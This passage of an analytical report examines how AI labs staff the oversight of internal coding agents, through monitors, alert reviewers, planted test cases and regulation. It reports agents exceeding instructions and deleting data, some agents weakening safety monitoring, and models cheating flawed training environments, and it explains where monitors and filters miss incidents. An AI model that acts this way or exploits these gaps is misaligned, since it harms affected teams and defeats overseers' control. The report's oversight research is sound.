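Anthropic also compared what happened under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

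Harm of level 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested. The result is consistent with the company's experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

However, users chose their own mode, so the comparison may be biased. Those who follow Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes production changes themselves will use manual mode more often when a mistake could destroy a live database. The bias could also run the other way, because people tend to use auto mode for long tasks, which give an agent more chances to do harm.

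The percentages also depend on which sessions the pipeline flagged. For example, manual and auto mode would be equally safe if each had 10,000 sessions and serious harm occurred in 63 of them. But if the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode.

Grading by a model adds another uncertainty. If the model made mistakes equally often in both groups, the gap would probably look smaller than it was. But its mistakes might depend on the mode. For instance, grading a manual session may require deciding whether clicking "approve" counts as explicitly asking for the action. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades.

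Auto mode became the default on August 14, which allows a better comparison. Among users who had never chosen a mode, researchers could compare serious harm just before and just after that date, counting it across all sessions instead of only the flagged ones.

### What employees catch that the classifier misses

Developers who know their own work sometimes recognise problems that auto mode's classifier misses. In its post on building auto mode, Anthropic reports testing the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Employees had refused some of these actions when the agent asked, and Anthropic had identified others afterwards. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine of them.

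In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a developer who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of the shared code, though she knows whether she has.

The 52 actions don't show how often developers use this knowledge, because Anthropic built the set partly from developers' successful refusals and couldn't include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

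### Who reads the alerts at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic and reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, after the agent has acted. More serious cases go to people for review within 30 minutes, which is fast enough to limit some kinds of damage but too slow to stop a deletion.

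OpenAI's monitoring system covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. Members of OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the moderate alerts.

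These reviewers are probably more independent than the developers who started the agents. It is less clear whether reviewing alerts is their main job. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. If each took half an hour, one person would need three to four hours a day to review them, so the teams could easily combine this work with other investigations.

The agents may have misbehaved more often than the small number of alerts suggests. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but GovAI points out that employees may notice only obvious cases. OpenAI also reported in October 2026 that some agents had weakened its safety monitoring, so a lack of alerts can also mean that the monitoring isn't working properly.

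### Researchers as reviewers at Anthropic

Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview describes monitor models that check its employees' use of agents. Software then removes common false alarms from the alerts and summarises the most worrying cases. Anthropic researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to cause harm, read about 50 transcripts a week and escalate some of them.

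The people reading the alerts presumably work mainly on research, which would make reading alerts a side duty. But their case is unusually favourable, because examples of agents misbehaving are useful for their research. A developer with a feature to deliver gains much less from reading a suspicious transcript.

The software that filters the monitors' flags to save researchers time also filters out some incidents. It discards 95% of one monitor's initial flags. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts of staged attacks into a day's traffic, the software passed on four. It also failed to pass on two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although a monitor had flagged both. Anthropic thinks this happened because the software focused on other kinds of risk. A full-time reviewer who saw only what the software passed on would have missed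 these incidents too.

If a researcher finds something strange, she reports it on Anthropic's internal messaging system, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are less likely to pursue rare failures with no clear path to a major incident. The company acknowledges that it has not evaluated how well these investigations catch misaligned behaviour. GovAI recommends that companies report what share of staged attacks reach human reviewers and what share of those the reviewers escalate. Without the second figure, outsiders cannot estimate the reviewers' catch rate.

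Anthropic also counts its other employees as a safeguard. It argues that they know the model's common mistakes and have an incentive to check its work because they deal with the consequences. This is a good argument for bugs in code that an employee will use herself, but a weaker one for harm to another team, such as the deletion of one of its jobs.

### What other companies disclose

GovAI knew of no company other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about monitoring its internal agents after they act. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging who reviews alerts from this monitoring at Google or elsewhere, or what other work those reviewers do.

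In an article on Amazon's doubts about having people approve agents' actions, The Next Web reports that Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, favours AI-led defence against cyberattacks, overseen by people. He was not talking about checking Google's own coding agents. Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security said that people who have to approve one action after another start out doing it well but soon do it poorly. That fits the laboratory evidence, but he gave no figures.

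Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so the logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. The person who deployed the agent stays responsible for what it does, even without having approved each step. This arrangement makes failures easier to trace, but it can leave oversight with someone who has other work to do.

### Flags that arrived faster than people could judge them

Anthropic has described one case in which its human reviewers made the wrong decisions. AI models learn partly by practising in training environments, which set tasks and reward success. If an environment has a flaw, a model can earn the reward by cheating and may then learn to cheat elsewhere. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides what to do about each one.

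According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in that time and put the flagged ones back only after fixing them.

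This confirms that people at an AI company dismiss true alerts, as security analysts do, but it doesn't establish why. The reviewers may have had too little time, or the flags may have been hard to understand. Anthropic doesn't report how many flags the reviewers wrongly dismissed or whether they had other jobs. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. That should help if reviewers were too ready to assume a false alarm, but it could make the backlog worse if they were short of time.

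Separately, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work. The engineers were strengthening defences rather than reviewing alerts, but the example shows that an AI company can suspend its engineers' main work when it considers safety work urgent enough.

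### Twice as many code changes, fewer of them reviewed

Many software developers already check other people's work as a side duty. A colleague usually reviews each change between her own tasks before it goes into the company's shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year.

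The company reached the target after ten months. The average developer submitted 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Total changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so changes per reviewer about doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of code changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
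| Received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes than before but also left many more unreviewed. Of every 100 changes in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 in the earlier period, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Incentive theory predicts this pattern when an employer sets a target for producing code but not for reviewing it, but it could also occur if reviewers ran out of time. The company also began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the decline in human review was deliberate. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully.

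Reviewers didn't seem to neglect AI-written code more than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They suggest that the company's automated reviewers, better AI models or both may have made up for some of the lost human review.

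The reversal rate doesn't show that the human reviews were unnecessary, because developers reverse a faulty change only if someone notices the fault. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and developers notice and reverse three-quarters of them. If the share of faulty changes rises to 3% but developers notice and reverse only half, they still reverse 1.5% of all changes. He and colleagues also warn that such measures miss other defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain.

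Code review has also declined at organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. Changes with traces of AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely than others to have a formal human review. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for these changes and to 46% for the others.

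The fall in both groups suggests that reviewers are spreading their attention more thinly over all code. However, some changes in the second group probably involved AI use that left no trace. Comments per line can also fall because changes get longer, even if reviewers spend as much time on each change as before.

### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

Counts of comments and approvals show little about how a person checks an agent's work. The computational biology team that Passi and Singh observed gave its agents repeatable tasks and examined the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously. The team had found the fruit-fly shortcut this way.

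In another task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A fly alternates these legs as it walks, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong. This check took far less time than reading a log, but he had to know how flies walk.

The plot could also look right when the labels were wrong. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If the agent moved data between them without adjusting the numbering, it would attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code would still run without errors, and the two lines would still alternate. To find the mistake, someone would have to suspect it and compare the frame numbers.

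The team also disagreed about how much guidance to give the agents. Detailed instructions leave an agent fewer decisions that someone must check later, but they take time to write, and the scientist has to anticipate what could go wrong. The supervisor also worried that they would give away the solution and make the test less informative. In one small trial, an agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run.

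Passi and Singh recommend that organisations provide dedicated time, training and staff for oversight instead of adding it to a full workload. They also recommend specifying who can stop an agent or demand that it repeat its work. They observed that a proper check can require a lot of expertise and effort, which supports providing dedicated resources, but they didn't compare laboratories with and without these resources.

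The purpose of the observed team's project was to evaluate agents. A biologist using the same agent for her own research would have to think of the frame-numbering problem while trying to finish a paper, and she would have less reason to look for it if the results were what she had hoped for.

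## What the evidence implies for staffing oversight at AI labs

AI labs can dedicate very different amounts of time and staff to oversight. A lab can leave each developer to approve her own agent's actions, or let an automated monitor decide and send her only the exceptions. It can have colleagues take turns reviewing, with time reserved for it. Or it can hire a dedicated team to handle alerts, with or without experts temporarily assigned from other teams.

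| Arrangement | Attention | Time | Incentives | Independence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves each action | Divided | Seconds per prompt | Favour approval | None | Constant interruptions |
| Monitor decides, user handles exceptions | Divided, with few interruptions | Minutes per exception | Favour lifting the block | Little, since the user can overrule the monitor | Building and testing the monitor |
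| Colleagues take turns in protected time | Undivided during the session | A few hours a week | Depend on who appraises them | Good if they review other teams' agents | Lost work and slow answers |
| Dedicated team handles alerts | Undivided, but boredom is a risk | The whole shift | Can reward good reviewing | Good if the team has its own reporting line | Salaries and lost context |
| Dedicated team with rotating experts | Undivided for the team, divided for experts | The whole shift, plus experts' hours | Good for the team, mixed for experts | Good if the team makes the decision | Salaries and experts' time |

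### When the user decides

Having users approve every action takes staff time that doesn't appear in any oversight budget. Suppose a lab has 1,000 developers who each answer 20 prompts a day and lose a minute and a half on each, including the time it takes to get back into their code. Together they lose 500 hours a day, equivalent to the work of about 62 full-time employees. Developers who approve prompts without reading them lose less time but provide less protection. A sandbox would make many prompts unnecessary, but Anthropic describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

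A monitor that screens the agent's actions first saves most of the time it would take a developer to review them, and it probably catches more harmful ones, as Anthropic's classifier did in the experiment with paid testers. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a developer whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day has about four mistaken blocks to sort out. She can take several minutes over each, and she knows what she asked the agent to do. But she wants the agent to continue, so she has a reason to overrule a correct block. She also doesn't review the harmful actions that the monitor allows.

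The lab can reduce the conflict of interest by settling in advance who handles which exceptions. The developer should decide whether the agent may overwrite her own draft, since she is the best judge and would bear the loss. Someone outside her team should decide whether the agent may delete another team's jobs or publish a file, after asking her what she meant.

### When someone else decides

Giving colleagues protected time for review improves their incentives only if their managers expect correspondingly less of their main work. Reviewing takes a few hours of each person's week, and responses are slow because an alert has to wait for the next session. This arrangement therefore suits transcripts of completed work better than actions that someone still has to stop.

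A dedicated team can answer at any hour the lab is willing to staff. The lab can appraise the team's members on their reviewing, and they see alerts from every team, so they may notice when several agents start making the same mistake. But they know less about each project, and developers may not trust them, just as staff at some nuclear plants didn't trust their dedicated advisers.

Rotating experts can supply the knowledge that dedicated reviewers lack. Suppose an agent has started cancelling training runs. A dedicated reviewer pauses it and asks that month's expert on training infrastructure whether this is a routine clean-up. The expert explains what the runs were for, and the reviewer decides whether the agent may continue. If the lab had 47 alerts a week and a quarter of them each needed 20 minutes of an expert's time, the experts would together spend about four hours a week on them.

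Answering these questions is still a side duty for the expert, and she may not pick up the phone when she is busy. But the reviewer has already noticed the problem for her, and the agent stays paused until the expert answers.

Rotation may also protect independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Johann Laux's proposal to rotate overseers or limit their terms, so that they are less likely to adopt the interests of the organisation they check. A lab that rotated everyone would keep losing its most experienced reviewers, so it makes more sense to rotate the experts and keep a permanent core.

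### What side-duty overseers do better

Only the developer who typed "clean up old branches" knows which branches she meant. Colleagues may also take an objection more seriously from someone who does the same work, which is partly why the NRC preferred senior operators as reactor advisers. Other work also gives reviewers variety. In one simulator experiment, people who only watched a dull display caught fewer failures than people busy with several tasks. If many engineers spend some time reviewing agents, more of them will learn how agents fail.

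A lab can get much of this benefit without having overseers check agents while facing deadlines for other work. Reviewers can ask the developer what she meant, and the lab can rotate respected engineers through the review team and vary the reviewers' tasks. But asking the developer takes time, and she would like the agent to continue. For small, reversible actions in her own project, her immediate judgement is probably more useful than an outsider's independence.

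### Five people for three hours of work a day

The number of alerts matters as much as these advantages. Suppose a lab gets 1,000 alerts in 150 days, about as many as OpenAI reported at moderate severity. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 3.3 hours a day.

Agents run at night and at weekends as well as during office hours. An employee with a 40-hour week is on duty for about 34 hours a week on average, after holidays, illness and training. Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time people (168 / 34).

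A dedicated team of five reviewers would spend only 14% of its time on duty reviewing alerts. If each reviewer costs the lab $300,000 a year, the team costs $1.5 million. Engineers who reviewed the same alerts alongside their main work would spend about 1,200 hours a year on them, worth roughly $206,000. A lab with few alerts will be tempted to make oversight a side duty when the dedicated team costs about seven times as much. But this comparison makes side duty look better than it is, because it leaves out interruptions, night calls and the harm from any extra alerts that busy engineers miss.

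With ten times the alerts, reviewers have 33 hours of work a day, so one person on duty at a time can't keep up. Two can handle the average load, but alerts don't arrive evenly. The table uses a standard queueing model in which alerts arrive at random, at the same average rate day and night, and reviews average 30 minutes but vary widely in length.

| | 1,000 alerts in 150 days | 10,000 alerts, two on duty | 10,000 alerts, three on duty |
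|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Share of duty time spent on alerts | 14% | 69% | 46% |
| Cost per alert | $616 | $123 | $185 |
| Alerts that wait more than 30 minutes | 6% | 31% | 4% |

A lab with ten times as many alerts needs two or three times as many staff, depending on how quickly it wants an answer. A team with two reviewers on duty costs only about one and a half times as much as the same reviewing done as a side duty. Real queues would probably be longer than in the queueing model, because one faulty agent can set off dozens of alerts within minutes.

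At the lower volume, even full-time reviewers don't get much practice. Five people sharing 47 alerts a week see about nine each. Six engineers, each with four hours of protected time a week, could just about handle the same alerts and would see about eight each.

Such a lab should probably use protected time or a small daytime team if its monitor can pause an agent without waiting for a person. Alerts can then wait until morning, and the lab loses some of the agent's work but no data. If the monitor can't pause agents, the lab could let them make risky changes only while a reviewer is on duty. Covering 12 hours each weekday takes 60 hours a week, or two people instead of the five needed for round-the-clock cover. A lab with ten times the alerts has enough work for a dedicated team and little reason to spread it among busy engineers.

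### Planting test cases

None of these calculations shows how many harmful actions the reviewers would catch. Airports face the same problem with baggage screeners, who rarely see a real weapon. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes their solution, threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The software then immediately shows her whether she caught it, according to TechDispatch.

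A lab could test its reviewers with altered transcripts from its own agents. Someone outside the review team copies a real transcript, inserts a harmful action that never runs, and puts the case in the queue with the real alerts. After the reviewer decides, the system records her decision and how long she took, and tells her it was a test. The lab can also test users who approve prompts by replacing the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did.

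The number of tests depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a true catch rate p and a margin of error m, the usual formula for 95% confidence is

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

If a team's true catch rate is 50%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 test cases (0.25 × 384). A team that caught 48 of the 96 could conclude that its true rate was probably between 40% and 60%. The tests would take 48 hours of reviewing at half an hour each, spread over about 14 weeks at one a day. Halving the margin to five points would require 384 tests.

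The lab would need 96 tests per group to estimate the difference between dedicated reviewers and colleagues in protected time to within about 14 points. Individual scores are even less certain. Someone who caught 10 of 20 tests has a margin of error of 22 points, so her manager shouldn't rank her against a colleague who caught 12. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* makes a similar point about airport screeners and recommends pooling enough data before judging anyone.

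It also recommends a large library of threats representative of what screeners have to find. Variety matters at least as much for AI agents. In the experiment on silent defects, the catch rate depended heavily on the kind of fault, so a lab could get almost any result by choosing the right test cases. The lab should include near misses from its own records, such as the agent that tried to publish an internal report, and some actions that are harmful only because of what the user asked for. It should also replace cases once reviewers recognise them.

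Planted tests can be a valid measure of how well reviewers catch real problems. At one European airport, screeners' results on planted images predicted how well they did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. But if the test cases look artificial, good results would be weak evidence of how reviewers handle real ones. The lab also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who stops everything would catch every test.

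Adding test cases also lowers the miss rate they are meant to measure, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. If a lab adds one harmful case a day to seven mostly harmless alerts, about one alert in eight is worth stopping. The measured rate applies only while the tests continue, which is a good reason to run them permanently.

A lab should plant some test cases upstream of the monitor, to measure the whole system, and others directly in the reviewers' queue, to show how much the reviewers contribute to missed cases. It should also occasionally let a test run to the end, to find out whether a reviewer at 3 am can pause the agent and reach the expert on call.

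### Who appraises the overseers

A lab could use test results to judge its oversight team on both the share of problems it catches and the false alarms it raises. This would be better than counting closed alerts, which rewards quick dismissals, or counting objections, which rewards false alarms. For an engineer who spends a tenth of her week reviewing, the most important step is for her manager to cut her output target by a tenth.

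The lab's head of oversight should write the full appraisal of each dedicated reviewer and part of the appraisal of anyone who reviews as a side duty. The State Department OIG noted that the department's rules made embassy security officers accountable to its chief information security officer. In practice, embassy managers rated them. A lab could make the same mistake by naming a head of oversight but leaving appraisals to the engineers' product managers.

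Even a dedicated team with its own manager works for the company whose agents it checks. TechDispatch describes field experiments with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received an AI system's recommendations on hiring or lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Stopping a dangerous command usually serves the employer's interests, so the result matters more when the company would gain from carrying on, such as when reviewers want to delay a launch. In those cases the team needs a way to report to someone above the launch manager, such as a committee of the board.

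### Authority to pause an agent

A reviewer should be able to pause any agent without asking its owner first. Suppose a pause costs $200 in lost work and a harmful action costs $50,000. If pausing would prevent the harm, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of harm is above one in 250. A reviewer who expects an angry message from the agent's owner may wait until she is nearly certain of harm. TechDispatch warns that overseers can use their authority only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system, so the lab should not hold a mistaken pause against the reviewer.

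Restarting the agent deserves more care than pausing it, because a pause doesn't make a harmful action safe. The lab could require two people to approve any action that can't be undone. TechDispatch distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from parallel checks, in which each person decides without knowing the other's decision. Searching together did not help people find rare targets in Wolfe's experiments, so parallel checks seem safer, but they double the work and suit only a few serious cases.

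If harm still gets through, the lab should find out why the reviewer missed it before blaming her. TechDispatch recommends asking why the system allowed an unmanageable number of alerts, or why the procedures didn't guide her in time. Investigators who ask only why she didn't stop the action will probably leave those conditions in place for the next reviewer.

### Too many alerts and too few

The EU lets airport screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, cites a study in which working screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A transcript takes far longer to read than an X-ray image, so labs shouldn't simply copy the 20-minute limit. They can set their own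 by comparing reviewers' catch rates on test cases in the first and fourth hours of a shift.

A lab also needs a plan for sudden bursts of alerts. When hydrogen caught fire at the Maine Yankee nuclear plant in 1991, operators from another shift were immediately available. The control room staff still had too much to do, which contributed to their failure to notify some key people, according to an NRC notice enclosed with Partlow's letter. Extra people help more if the lab has already decided who will read new alerts, find out what the agent has done and contact the affected teams.

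A reviewer who gets only two alerts in a shift can use the quiet hours to read transcripts that the monitor didn't flag, which keeps her in practice and may reveal what the monitor misses. Reading 20 per shift, with three shifts a day, comes to about 22,000 a year. But if one session in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of that size would contain only about two harmful sessions. TechDispatch recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is higher, which here could mean sessions with access to live databases or with permission prompts turned off.

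### Which recommendations have direct support

Some of this advice rests on experiments with AI agents, but much of it is borrowed from other fields.

| Recommendation | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Let a monitor check actions first | Direct: it caught far more dangerous commands than people did | Not needed |
| Show reviewers facts that the request leaves out | Direct: volunteers refused more unsafe requests | Not needed |
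| Tell reviewers how they did on test cases | Some: programmers fixed more silent defects after feedback | Airport screening |
| Limit how many cases people judge in a row | Some: testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts | Airport screening, heart monitoring |
| Free overseers from competing work | None that isolates the effect | Flight simulators, control towers |
| Change who appraises overseers | None | Embassies, incentive theory |
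| Give reviewers authority to pause agents | None on the effect of this authority | Hospital monitoring |
| Add rotating experts to a dedicated team | None | Nuclear control rooms |

The evidence for changing labs' software is stronger than the evidence for changing who does the checking. A lab unsure whether to hire a dedicated team could spend a few months assigning alerts at random to either dedicated reviewers or engineers with time set aside for review. It could plant the same test cases for both groups, then expand whichever arrangement does better for its cost.

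### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but sets no general staffing level. Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Stopping safely would matter for an agent that is moving a database, because an interruption halfway through could leave the data incomplete.

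Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since participants in the flight simulator experiments missed failures despite a warning. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

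According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. But they remain free to organise their own resources, and the article doesn't mention protected time or competing duties. An employer could argue that a busy developer with the right training is enough, while a regulator could reply that "support" includes enough time. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that many organisations simply point to an organisational chart.

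These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028. The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. It would probably cover an agent that ranks a lab's job applicants, but usually not the lab's internal coding agent.

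In the United States, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, making voluntary commitments that are more relevant to overseeing a lab's own agents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

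Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

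The published commitments don't specify how large the internal team must be or whether its members may have other jobs. A company could meet the first deadline by giving ten busy engineers an additional title. The accord also makes the internal team responsible for checking that monitoring works, which is a different task from reading the alerts. The team would therefore be a natural choice to plant the test cases, while other people review the alerts.

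Auditors should ask for the actual rota and for the results of tests that use planted cases. When the NRC surveyed reactor advisers in 1991, it found that some plants had never made changes they had told the agency they planned to make. An auditor who reads only a lab's oversight policy could likewise miss a difference between the policy and what staff do. The auditor would learn more by checking who was on duty on a particular night, what other work that person had to finish, and how many planted cases reviewers caught that month.
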